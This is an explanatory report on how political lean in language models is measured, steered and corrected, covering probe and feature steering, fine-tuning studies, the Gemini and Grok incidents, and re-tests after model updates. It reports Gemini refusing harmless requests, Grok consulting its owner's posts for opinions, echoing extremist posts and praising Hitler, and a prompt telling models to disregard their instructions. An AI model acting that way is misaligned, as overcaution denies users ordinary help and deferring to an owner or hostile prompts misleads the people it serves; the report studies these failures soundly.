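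Tam's pushes did not always have the intended effect, failing on two of the five prompts presented in full. Pushing in either direction produced opposition to repealing Obamacare, and on expanding the Supreme Court, the push to the right produced a defence of a 13-seat court. Deleting the direction from *h* altogether was no more reliable. It made a sentence about Bernie Sanders neutral but turned the one about Medicare for All conservative, while the one about Obamacare still leaned left. Partisan information evidently also lies outside the single direction the probe found, which fits the partial success of freezing political neurons during fine-tuning.

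### Steering in five languages

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, used a questionnaire to measure the effects of steering. They first gave the Political Compass Test to seven open chat models in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the instruction in each language. Larger models scored further towards the libertarian left, and answers in English were usually among the furthest in that direction. Turkish and Slovenian answers were often nearer the centre or to the right of it. For the largest Aya model, made by Cohere, scores on the social axis differed significantly in 53 of the 91 pairs of languages.

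The team then steered the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B through its *attention heads*, the components in each layer that carry information from one word to another. For each head, they trained a probe to distinguish liberal from conservative English text, and the best probe was right 90% of the time. They steered the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, a quarter of the total, along the average difference between the two kinds of text. The strength was 25, meaning 25 standard deviations of the head's ordinary variation in that direction.

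In English, the score moved towards the intended side under all 11 wordings, which is more consistent than the results of most prompts. The same directions, found with English text, also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. Gurgurov and colleagues plot the shifts without giving their size in numbers, but they count the replies that gave no usable answer. The table shows the average number of these replies out of 62 propositions.

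| Language | Before steering | Steered to conservative | Steered to liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 |

When steered towards liberal answers in Turkish, the model did not answer more than half of the test questions, so its new measured position is based only on the rest. Choosing the steering strength from English results alone would have hidden this problem. The damage also depended on the direction of steering, and in Romanian it came from steering towards conservative answers.

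### *The Neutral Mask*

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B to see how training had affected the partisan direction. Tam gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences on politics, history, science and everyday matters. The base model wrote in whatever partisan voice the opening suggested, calling abortion access "a right, not a privilege" and Medicare for All a disaster. The chat model explained the subject or listed the arguments on each side. Its scores along the partisan direction spanned 0.40 from lowest to highest, compared with 1.75 for the base model.

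Tam broke the signals down further with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites each list of 4,096 numbers as a combination of at most 64 entries, called features, from a dictionary of 32,768. Tam read the tweets that activated the most partisan features and identified five features that concerned policy, such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive advocacy. These five were active on a few of the 84 prompts in the base model and on none in the chat model.

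For the steering test, Tam used two policy features, three style features and, as a control, the full partisan direction. Tam applied each at strengths of −6, −3, 0, 3 and 6 to 12 prompts, producing 360 texts each from the base and chat models. With the anti-Biden feature at 6, the base model wrote that federal diversity programmes "are a joke", while the chat model, at the same setting, described what the programmes are for. With the progressive feature, the base model argued for the programmes and the chat model again described them. Steering did not affect either model's advice on cooking a steak.

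Tam concludes that training left the partisan structure intact and cut its connection to the output, so the chat model's neutrality is a mask that could slip. Part of the argument is that steering moved the partisan score by exactly the same amount in both versions, for instance by 1.46 with the anti-Biden feature at 6. The paper explains that the shifts match because they depend only on a dot product. If *d* is the feature's direction and *α* the strength, then

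(*h* + *α**d*)·*w* − *h*·*w* = *α*(*d*·*w*).

The signal *h* cancels out, so the shift would be 1.46 in any model with lists of the same length, even one filled with random numbers. The shift is therefore not evidence that the chat model kept anything. The five directions also prove little on their own, because researchers can write down any direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, whether or not the model uses it.

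The narrower range of scores is also weak evidence. Tam trained the probe only on the chat model and cautions that the base model's scores therefore have no clear partisan meaning. Even in the chat model, the score partly reflects layout. It averaged 0.169, on the Republican side, although the text was balanced. Most of that offset was a constant that came from the tweets used to build the dictionary. Among the features, by far the largest contributor was one for numbered points and formal citations, which were more common in Republican tweets. Adjusting the model until this score reached 0 might therefore mainly reduce its use of numbered lists.

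Tam also suggests that forced-choice tests may have produced the left lean found in other studies, since the chat model was balanced when it could write freely. That may be true of this model on these prompts, but it can't explain why Americans surveyed about free-text answers from other models also saw a left lean.

### Robust neutrality or a hidden lean

The steering results also support a more favourable reading, in which training taught the chat model to describe political subjects in a way that holds up under interference. Tam applied the same steering to the base and chat models, and only the base model turned partisan. On this reading, a useful assistant should keep its knowledge of partisan language.

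That reading has limits, because the same model that stayed neutral in *The Neutral Mask* produced partisan text in *The Amplifying Mirror* and changed its questionnaire answers for Gurgurov and colleagues. The strength of the interventions may partly explain the difference. Gurgurov and colleagues intervened on 256 attention heads at once, and *The Amplifying Mirror* used the whole partisan direction at a strength tied to the size of the signal. The setting may also have mattered, as it did when models named candidates through the API but not in the apps. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, the chat model finished the sentence "Medicare for All would", while in *The Neutral Mask* it began a new explanation, as an assistant would. Its neutrality seems robust to modest interventions while it acts as an assistant, and less so elsewhere.

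Steering moved the same model both left and right, so successfully moving it in one direction doesn't reveal a hidden lean. It mainly shows that the model can write for either side, which any user could learn by asking it to. Evidence that a lean had been suppressed would have to show that the old lean is easier to restore than a new one is to introduce.

Liu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on models whose earlier political training they had controlled. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B to lean to one side, then put them through one or two later training stages that kept or changed that lean. Finally, they tried to push each model to the opposite side, either with a prompt telling it to disregard its instructions and choose the other party's answer, or by further fine-tuning on that party's answers. The table shows the share of answers that flipped, first for models with one later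 stage and then for those with two.

| First lean | Final lean | Flipped by the prompt | Flipped by further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | Democratic | 14%, 11% | 26%, 28% |
| Neutral | Democratic | 39%, 54% | 29%, 41% |
| Republican | Democratic | 2%, 6% | 37%, 83% |
| Republican | Republican | 2%, 1% | 20%, 25% |
| Neutral | Republican | 10%, 15% | 36%, 44% |
| Democratic | Republican | 6%, 6% | 35%, 62% |

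After two later training stages, further fine-tuning flipped more answers in models that once had the opposite lean than in models that started out neutral: 83% versus 41% for Democratic models, and 62% versus 44% for Republican models. The old lean had apparently left something in the weights that made it easier to restore. After a single later stage, the difference was small or absent. The prompt, however, flipped fewer answers in the reversed models than in those that had started neutral, so a user would be unlikely to bring out the old lean just by asking.

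(A third method, shrinking the last stage's changes to the weights, flipped up to 59% of answers in reversed models. That is close to undoing the training that reversed them, so the result is hardly surprising.)

The training method also affected whether a political lean could be cancelled. Liu and colleagues started with eleven models that ranged from wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic. A second round of fine-tuning brought all of them to a score of 0.5 when between 40% and 60% of the answers in the training mixture were Democratic. DPO on a balanced mixture left the models near where they began, and correcting the most extreme ones took a clear majority of opposing answers. Some models never reached 0.5 when the training included GRPO, which has the model produce several answers and rewards the better ones. If a model always gives the Republican answer, GRPO has no Democratic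 answer to reward.

This evidence has two gaps for a developer aiming at neutrality. A score of 0.5, like a questionnaire average of 0, can come from partisan answers that cancel out. The researchers also pushed each finished model away from the side it still slightly favoured, so a once-Republican model that now scored 0.48 was pushed towards the Democrats. To find out whether neutral models return to their old leaning, researchers would have to fine-tune each one towards both parties with equal numbers of examples and see whether it moves further towards its old side.

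## Case reports of corrections that overshot

The fine-tuning and steering experiments used copies of models that nobody else depended on. Companies, however, adjust products that millions of people are using, and outsiders mostly hear about an adjustment when it goes wrong. Two cases are especially well known. In February 2024, Google's Gemini drew historically impossible pictures of people. Between May and July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI rewrote Grok's instructions several times, and the results included praise for Adolf Hitler. The Grok case is more informative because xAI had published many of the instructions, and The New York Times later tested the model with them and measured the answers.

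### Gemini's pictures of people

Image generators of the time often drew white men when users asked for a doctor or a chief executive. Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people instead, so that requests for football players or someone walking a dog wouldn't always produce the same kind of person. But Gemini also varied the people in historical scenes where doing so was inaccurate. Users posted its pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from 1943, along with the popes and Vikings that President Trump's order later cited. Some also found that it refused to draw white people.

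On 22 February 2024, about three weeks after the launch, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible for the product, explained the failure on the company's blog the next day. He said that the tuning had made no exception for requests that clearly shouldn't show a range of people, and that the model had become much more cautious than Google intended, so it refused harmless requests. He would not promise that Gemini would never produce another embarrassing image. Google began restoring the feature in late August, with a newer image model and at first only for some paying users.

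Google was trying to correct a bias in pictures, not a lean in political answers, though many Americans saw the result as political. The correction was applied too broadly. A human illustrator given the same brief would know it doesn't cover the German army of 1943, but Google had to anticipate such exceptions and build them in. Raghavan didn't explain how much of the tuning was training and how much was instructions added to users' requests, so the case is weak evidence about either method on its own.

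### The South African insertion of May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of the Grok account that replies to users on X. For several hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, people who asked the account about HBO Max's new name or cuts to Medicaid got remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. In an explanation reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an unauthorised change that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI did not name the person responsible or release the wording.

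An instruction about one subject needs a condition that limits it to questions about that subject. Either this instruction had no such condition or Grok didn't follow it.

The insertion had less effect on what Grok wrote about the subject. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, quotes Grok's reply to a question about a baseball pitcher's pay. The reply left out baseball, called the genocide claim "highly debated" and then reported that South African courts and officials had called the narrative "imagined". If whoever made the change wanted Grok to endorse the claim, Grok did not do so in this reply.

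xAI restored the previous prompt, as The Decoder reported. It also promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to add checks on prompt changes, and to staff a monitoring team around the clock. The company had dealt with a similar problem in February, when users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed an employee who "thought it would help", and xAI withdrew the instruction.

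### "Politically incorrect"

In June, Grok told a user that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. He also asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use as training data. Czopek found replies claiming that exposure to second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man.

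xAI changed the published prompt on the evening of Sunday 6 July, according to Business Today's *Elon Musk's Grok gets updated to become a 'politically incorrect' chatbot* (2025). The company now instructed Grok to treat subjective opinions in the media as biased. Grok was also to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided it could substantiate them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, contrasted this with a version from two months earlier, which had only warned Grok against deferring automatically to mainstream authority or media. The change in wording looks modest. Users soon reported an answer in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

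On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in replies to X users, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked Jewish surnames to left-wing extremism. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally restored discarded instructions. They stayed in force for 16 hours, until xAI took the account offline. The company then ran *ablations*, which test the effect of removing parts of a system, and blamed three lines in the instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

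Two of those lines describe a style and have no political content. When Grok applied that style to extremist posts, it echoed them. A reviewer who checked the prompt only for political content could easily have approved both lines. Musk's comment that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" fits this account.

The discarded instructions can't explain everything. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* describes a thread from the previous weekend, before those instructions went live. A user asked whether a particular group was putting subversive themes into Hollywood films, and Grok answered yes and named Jewish executives. An earlier Grok reply on the subject had criticised "antisemitic myths". The 6 July prompt or an unannounced change may have caused the difference, but replies can also vary by chance.

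Outsiders have trouble checking xAI's explanation. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, pointed out that the line about offending people doesn't appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. The company had promised in May to publish its prompts, but it was still updating the public copy by hand.

### The New York Times replays the prompts

Later that summer, The New York Times measured the effect of these changes in *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, using 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the reporters put the questions to Grok through its API, with the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. If the model behind the API stays the same, any consistent difference between the answers comes from the prompt.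 The reporters collected thousands of answers, which reduces the effect of chance on each question.

Grok's answers became steadily more conservative from May onwards, apart from one interruption, described in heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*. Immediately after the antisemitic posts, xAI rolled back the "politically incorrect" instruction, and the answers moved sharply to the left. Days later they moved right again. On 11 July, xAI had instructed Grok to be more independent and to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". On 15 July, it restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

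The first two of the table's three examples come from the Times's replays, according to The Decoder. The third comes from an exchange that WBUR (2025) described, in which Musk disliked Grok's first answer and said he would "fix that by morning".

| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has the left or the right been more violent since 2016? | Can't say "without neutral statistics" (16 May) | The left, by number of incidents (6 July) |
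| How many genders are there? | "Potentially infinite" (8 July) | Two (11 July) |
| What is the greatest threat to Western civilisation? | "Misinformation and disinformation" | "Low fertility rates" |

The first row also shows that an answer's political leaning can shift with the statistic it uses. The June remark that angered Musk was about how deadly the violence was, while the July answer counted incidents. Both could be true, but a user who asked only once would see only one of them.

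The totals are better evidence than single answers like these. According to the Times, as quoted by FlowingData, more than half of the 41 answers had moved to the right by 11 July, especially on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The Decoder reports instead that the social answers "still leaned left". Answers that moved left mean that the correction had the opposite effect on those topics, whereas answers that merely stayed on the left would mean that it was too weak. heise likewise reports that the gap between subject areas grew.

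The totals alone are modest evidence of an overall shift. For example, a split of 22 answers to the right and 14 to the left would fit the Times's description, but a fair coin tossed 36 times gives a result at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. The way the answers divided by subject is harder to explain by chance. If the movements were random, answers to both economic and social questions should have moved left and right about equally often. The counts also leave out how far each answer moved, so a few large shifts to the right could outweigh several small ones to the left.

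The quoted instructions concern Grok's attitude to the media and its willingness to offend. None of them mentions abortion or taxes, or asks for conservative answers, so the model's training determines what such an attitude implies on each subject. In the text Grok learned from, distrust of the media may go with free-market opinions and have a weaker or different connection with opinions on discrimination. This is only a guess, and the replays can't test it, but it would explain how one short prompt could shift Grok's answers differently on two groups of topics.

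The Times also tested the version of Grok that xAI sells to businesses, which doesn't have these instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, closer to ChatGPT's or Gemini's. The Decoder concludes that the public version's slant came from deliberate editorial choices. The comparison supports the claim that the prompts caused the slant, whatever xAI intended by each line. It doesn't show that the business version was neutral, since outside raters have usually placed ChatGPT left of centre, and Grok 4 also scored left of centre on Promptfoo's statements.

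Replaying prompts also has limits. The reporters could test only the prompts they had, and the published history did not include the lines that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts. The account on X also read the surrounding thread and could search the web, so its replies could be much worse than answers to calmly worded survey questions under the same prompt. A replay of the prompt xAI published on 6 July might have found only a moderate shift to the right, even though Grok was praising Hitler on X that week.

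### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the antisemitic posts. Users soon noticed that it looked up Musk's opinions before it answered some political questions. When someone asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, its visible reasoning included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports similar searches on abortion and immigration, but not on the best type of mango.

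The system prompt did not instruct Grok 4 to look up Musk's views. For contentious topics, it told Grok to find sources "representing all parties and stakeholders". Willison guessed that the model had learned that xAI built it and Musk owns xAI, and had inferred that it should use his opinions as a guide to its own. xAI later gave much the same explanation, saying that when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that, as Grok 4, it could look up what xAI or Musk had said.

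This explanation fits the longer answer, with a range of sources, that Grok gave when testers asked "Who should one" support instead of "Who do you" support. One result in AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) fits less well. Reporters asked "Should we colonize Mars?", which doesn't ask for Grok's own opinion, but Grok still began with Musk's recent posts and gave his view as its main answer. In most of AFP's tests, though, Grok didn't mention him.

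AFP also asked Grok whether it was instructed to consult Musk, and Grok replied that it was not. This matched the published prompt, but a chatbot's description of its own instructions is poor evidence of what they are. In May, for example, Grok attributed its replies about South Africa to a "rogue employee", an explanation that could have come from xAI's statement or other users' posts.

xAI's first remedy was another instruction. By 15 July the prompt required answers that "stem from your independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A comment in an earlier revision had promised "a fix to the underlying model". The revised prompt still allowed politically incorrect claims, according to MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*. xAI's announcement gave no count of the searches before and after the change, so outsiders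 could not tell from it how well the fix worked.

The same announcement described another fault. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none to give, so it searched the web, found a viral meme about its predecessor's posts and answered "MechaHitler". xAI then had to instruct Grok not to rely on outside sources about its own identity. Unlike the retraining that Liu and colleagues studied, a prompt does not change a model's weights, but the replies Grok had given under the withdrawn prompt were already on the web, where a model that searches can find them. Search still seems to shape Grok's politics, judging by the October 2026 voting-advice test summarised in Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026).

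### Bad practice or a crude tool

Defenders of political tuning can reply that xAI did it badly. Somebody bypassed the review process in May, and in July the company accidentally restored discarded instructions. The Times replayed prompts dated 6, 8, 11 and 15 July. Four changes in ten days left little time to test any of them. Running 41 questions through an API takes very little time or money, so a developer could measure a new instruction's effect before releasing it.

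Some of the fault may also lie in the model. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who found it "very credulous" to blame a prompt update, because a small change of prompt doesn't push other companies' models into Nazism. According to Willison's post, if the prompt did unlock the behaviour, that suggests xAI takes a looser approach to safety than its competitors. On this view, the same three lines would have made a better-trained model ruder but not antisemitic. Nobody appears to have published a test of those lines on such a model.

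Stray and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a balanced instruction that closed most of the approval gap without overshooting on average. It specified the form of the answer, whereas xAI's instructions specified an attitude and left Grok to work out how to apply it. This could explain much of the difference in the results, although the two studies used different models, questions and measures.

Carelessness is a convincing explanation for the South African replies and the worst of the antisemitic ones. It explains less about the results of the 11 July prompt. xAI wrote that prompt days after a public disgrace, when it had strong reason to be careful, and about a third of the answers still ended up further left than before. Grok 4 also didn't need a careless edit to start consulting Musk's views. Google's case falls in between. Its engineers had a reasonable aim and could have tested historical prompts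 before the launch, but no test covers every request users will make.

Czopek interviewed Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, who said that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond to people". xAI's edits to Grok support his point, since they took effect within hours and changed replies on subjects that they didn't mention. Such quick, easy edits are useful if the developer measures the effect of each one before release, but risky if the owner can demand a fix overnight.

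Whether a change counts as an overshoot also depends on the developer's target. xAI said it wanted Grok to have "political neutrality" and be "maximally truth-seeking", and the July versions were neither. But the company has marketed Grok as an alternative to left-leaning competitors. In Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, a spokesperson called Grok 4.20 "the only non-woke AI in existence". A developer with that aim could have counted the rightward shift on economic questions as a success and the leftward shift on social ones as the only failure.

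### How often corrections overshoot

Case reports can't give a failure rate, because journalists have little reason to write about a prompt change that worked. Let *f* be the share of changes that overshoot, *a* the chance that the press reports an overshoot, and *b* the chance that it reports a success. Among the reported changes, the share that overshot is

*fa* / (*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*).

Suppose the press reports 90% of overshoots and 0.2% of successes (both figures invented). If 2% of changes overshoot, overshoots make up 90% of the reported cases, and if 20% of changes overshoot, they make up 99%. A tenfold difference in the true rate would hardly change what a newspaper reader sees. To estimate the rate, researchers would need a complete list of a company's prompt and training changes, with a measurement before and after each one.

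The press also misses many overshoots, so counting scandals could underestimate the true rate. A reply about baseball that discusses South Africa is obviously wrong, but when a model's answers to tax questions shift by a few points, each user sees what looks like an ordinary answer. Reporters found the opposite shifts on economic and social questions only because they replayed the prompts weeks later.

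Grok's overcorrections were unusually easy for outsiders to detect. Grok replies in public on X, where users can compare and share its answers, and its owner announces some of his complaints and fixes there. From May 2025, xAI also published prompts that reporters could run themselves. A company whose chatbot answers only in private, under unpublished instructions, could make the same mistakes and leave outsiders little evidence of them.

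## Re-tests after model updates

Outsiders can check whether a political adjustment has lasted by asking a chatbot the same questions after an update and comparing the answers. Researchers have made such comparisons since ChatGPT's first weeks, mostly with OpenAI's models, but in many of them the test changed along with the model.

### Four ways to lose an adjustment

If a developer replaces a fine-tuned model with one trained from scratch, the political adjustment doesn't carry over, because the new model's weights don't correspond to the old one's. The developer has to repeat the political training, and the old examples may shift the new model too far or not far enough, since it starts with its own political lean.

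Training the same model further for another purpose also risks shifting its political leaning. Teaching it to refuse dangerous requests or write better code may change many of the weights behind its political answers, and that training does not reward keeping the earlier balance. In one of the fine-tuning experiments, even training on mathematics changed a model's questionnaire score.

An adjustment made only in the system prompt disappears when the developer replaces the prompt, as happened with Grok in July 2025. Developers disclose such changes inconsistently, as Metaxa and Engler (2026) point out in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*.

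Developers can also lose an adjustment through *quantization*, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Suppose retraining has moved one weight from 0.500 to 0.504 and another from 0.500 to 0.506, and the compressed format can hold only multiples of 0.01. Rounding returns the first weight to 0.50, which erases its change, and moves the second to 0.51, which makes its change two thirds larger. Eight-bit rounding usually has little effect on standard benchmarks, so a developer may not think to repeat the political tests.

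Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, wanted a version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, that would discuss subjects the Chinese government censors. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that Perplexity identified about 300 such topics and retrained the model with 40,000 prompts in several languages. The resulting model, R1-1776, kept the original's reasoning performance.

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager and colleagues then compared a compressed 8-bit copy of the 70-billion-parameter R1-1776 with the uncompressed 16-bit copy. The 8-bit copy refused ten groups of topics, and the 16-bit copy refused none. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 8-bit copy responded that it could not answer. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the uncompressed model during development but was running the compressed one in its API. Perplexity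 had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

This comparison isolates the effect of rounding unusually well, because the two copies differed only in how they stored the weights. But it covers only refusals in one model, and rounding might change a left–right lean more or less than it changes refusals. A developer can check this by testing the compressed model that users will get.

### ChatGPT's first months

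David Rozado tested ChatGPT on 5 and 6 December 2022, within a week of its release, and found a clear left lean. About two weeks later he repeated the tests, and three of four put the model nearer the centre. He suspected that OpenAI was moderating it. After 9 January 2023 he ran 15 tests, and 14 gave left-leaning results, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT has left-wing bias* reports.

The two counts measure different things. In December Rozado counted the tests on which ChatGPT had moved towards the centre, and in January he counted those on which it was left of the centre. A score that moved from −6 to −3 and stayed there would be included in both counts. He had also changed the set of tests, and one of the 15 January results came from the 15 December version of ChatGPT, because the newer version refused some of that quiz's questions. Rozado later called the December analyses preliminary and based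 on limited data. ChatGPT may well have changed over those weeks, but the results don't establish that OpenAI corrected an old lean which then returned.

OpenAI later offered dated versions of its models through the API, which made better comparisons possible. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,506 questions from public opinion surveys. The wording, access route and default system prompt stayed the same, and a low randomness setting limited the effect of chance.

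GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the questions in March and 22.1% in June. In an example from the paper, the March version predicted that the United States would become less important in the world, and the June version replied that it had no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 still answered nearly all of the questions, but 27% of its answers changed. Running the same version twice changed only 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June, so chance accounts for a small part of the difference.

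Neither figure shows whether the answers moved left or right, and GPT-3.5's changed answers could have left its overall leaning the same. GPT-4's refusals would be a bigger problem for a questionnaire study. A researcher who dropped missing answers would have scored the March version on about 1,470 questions and the June version on about 333, and any difference between the two scores might come from which questions each version answered.

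GPT-4's survey refusals may be a side effect of training for another purpose rather than an attempt by OpenAI to change its politics. The share of 100 sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21% to 5% over the same period, and Chen, Zaharia and Zou suspect that a stronger safety layer caused the drop.

In their coding test, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. Once the researchers removed these marks, 70% of the June answers worked, compared with 52% in March. A program that reads "agree" or "disagree" from a fixed place in an answer could also give wrong scores if an update changes the format.

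### Did newer GPT models move right?

Two studies of the older models suggest a move to the right. One of them, *Turning right?*, by Yifei Liu and two co-authors, gave the Political Compass Test to versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in developer mode, using three accounts. Hedrih (2025) reports in *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically* that newer versions scored further right but stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant. Euronews (2025) quotes the study as describing "a significant rightward tilt", but neither source gives the size of the shift.

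The size of a shift matters because the team repeated the test more than 3,000 times per model, which makes even very small shifts detectable. If the scores from single runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two averages of 3,000 runs has a standard error of √(2/3000), or 0.026. A shift of 0.06 points on a 20-point scale would then be statistically significant, though no user would notice it.

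*Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 scored −6.59 on the economic axis and −6.07 on the social axis, while GPT-4 scored −5.40 and −4.73. GPT-4 was more than a point closer to the centre on each axis but still well to the left.

The published results for later models conflict. In *Same Model, Different Politics?*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave the same 62 propositions to three generations of OpenAI models in English and Spanish.

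| Model | Economic, English | Economic, Spanish | Social, English | Social, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −2.77 | −1.72 | −4.15 | −4.24 |
| GPT-4o | −1.86 | −2.15 | −4.57 | −4.90 |
| GPT-5.2 | −3.65 | −3.34 | −5.20 | −5.77 |

On this evidence, GPT-5.2 is the furthest left and the most libertarian of the three models. The change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o is less clear. The economic score moved 0.90 points to the right in English and 0.43 to the left in Spanish, so the direction of the trend depends on the test language.

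*Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) also tested models up to GPT-5.2 but found that newer ones looked less left-leaning. Role-play may explain part of the disagreement. Levy Yeyati and his co-authors averaged each model's scores over six personas, one neutral and five from Argentine political traditions such as Peronism. If a model plays a Peronist more convincingly than its predecessor did, the average can shift even when the default answers stay the same. Aksoy and colleagues used dated model versions and several prompts, so their result is somewhat better evidence about the default lean.

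Scores from different studies can't be combined to measure change between models either. Going from Weber's score for GPT-3.5 to Levy Yeyati's English score for GPT-5.2 is a shift of 2.94 points to the right on the economic axis, but Levy Yeyati's own scores for the same two models show a shift of 0.89 points to the left. The two teams' scores for GPT-3.5 alone differ by 3.82 points, more than twice the largest gap between generations within either study.

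### Changes between releases

Comparing one release with the next misses any changes in between. *Changing Tunes* (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 200 questions on 12 political topics every week for 36 weeks. The answers were generally neutral but drifted slightly to the right, often when a new version came out, and became more hedged.

More hedging could explain some of the drift. Suppose a model's committed answers average −0.40, hedged answers count as 0, and the hedged share rises from 50% to 60%. The overall average then moves from −0.20 to −0.16, an apparent shift to the right, even though the committed answers still average −0.40.

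Comparisons between releases miss some short-lived changes. Metaxa and Engler run AI Watchman, which sends the same queries to models every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more prompts about abortion, then returned to its usual refusal rate a week later. They caution that this doesn't prove OpenAI made a deliberate decision. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) also reports abrupt shifts in 12 models queried almost daily around the election, only some of which matched known updates.

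*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) provides the most detailed record. Twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 actions by recent presidents from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country. He also had them rate 15 imagined reforms from 1 to 5. He used the ordinary public chat interfaces. He found three changes in the services. In the table, strength is the average size of a score regardless of its sign.

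| Chatbot | Dates | Change in the answers | What a user could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | From 27 September on | Strength fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and confidence dropped | Mainly a renamed menu option |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Six days, 18 to 24 September | Reforms rated 3.41 instead of 3.67, with longer comments | A different knowledge cutoff, if the user asked for it |
| Claude Opus 5 (high effort) | Five days, 15 to 21 September | Strength fell from 2.80 to 2.04, with more scores of 0 | Nothing |

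Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 did not change during the month, and Vasilyev doesn't know what caused the episode. He had already seen the data when he picked out the five days, which tends to exaggerate a difference. But he also compared all the days before 22 September with all the days from then on, a split fixed by the release of Opus 5.5, and 11 of 12 measures still differed significantly.

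Somebody who tested Opus 5 on 21 September and its successor a day or two later could have mistakenly concluded that the new model had stronger opinions, because Opus 5 itself did not return to normal until 22 September. A single day's testing is a weak baseline, even with thousands of questions.

The direction of the chatbots' scores was much more stable than their size, as with paraphrased questionnaires. Over the month, all five configurations gave positive average scores to the actions of Barack Obama and Joe Biden and negative ones to those of Donald Trump. These averages don't measure lean by themselves, because the presidents did different things and Claude Opus 5 helped choose the list of actions.

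### Why the Grok results are not a trend

Anyone who lines up the published results for Grok by date could conclude that xAI has moved it steadily from left to right.

| Version | Task | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (2025) | Agree or disagree with 2,500 statements | Model graders, left to right | Left of centre |
| Grok, in a paper of March 2026 | Role-play in 20 scenarios | Conservative to liberal values | Slightly right, within chance |
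| Grok 4.1 (2026) | Reply to prompts from Reddit | Approval from each side | Almost equal approval |
| Grok 4.3 (June 2026) | Answer 30 questions in 30 words | One reporter's labels | 12 answers left only, 10 right only |
| Grok 4.3 (July 2026) | Discuss abortion with users who reveal their politics | Model graders | Moves towards conservative users only |
| Grok 4.7 (October 2026) | Name a candidate after searching the web | Share of each party | 92% Republican |

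No two rows use both the same task and the same scoring method, so the model version is not the only thing that changes between rows. The two results for Grok 4.3 look quite different despite being only about a month apart. The last result also depended on web search. In *PoliticsBench*, the source of the second row, Grok's score fell by 8.44 points between the first and last stages of the role-play, which is more than its average distance from 0.

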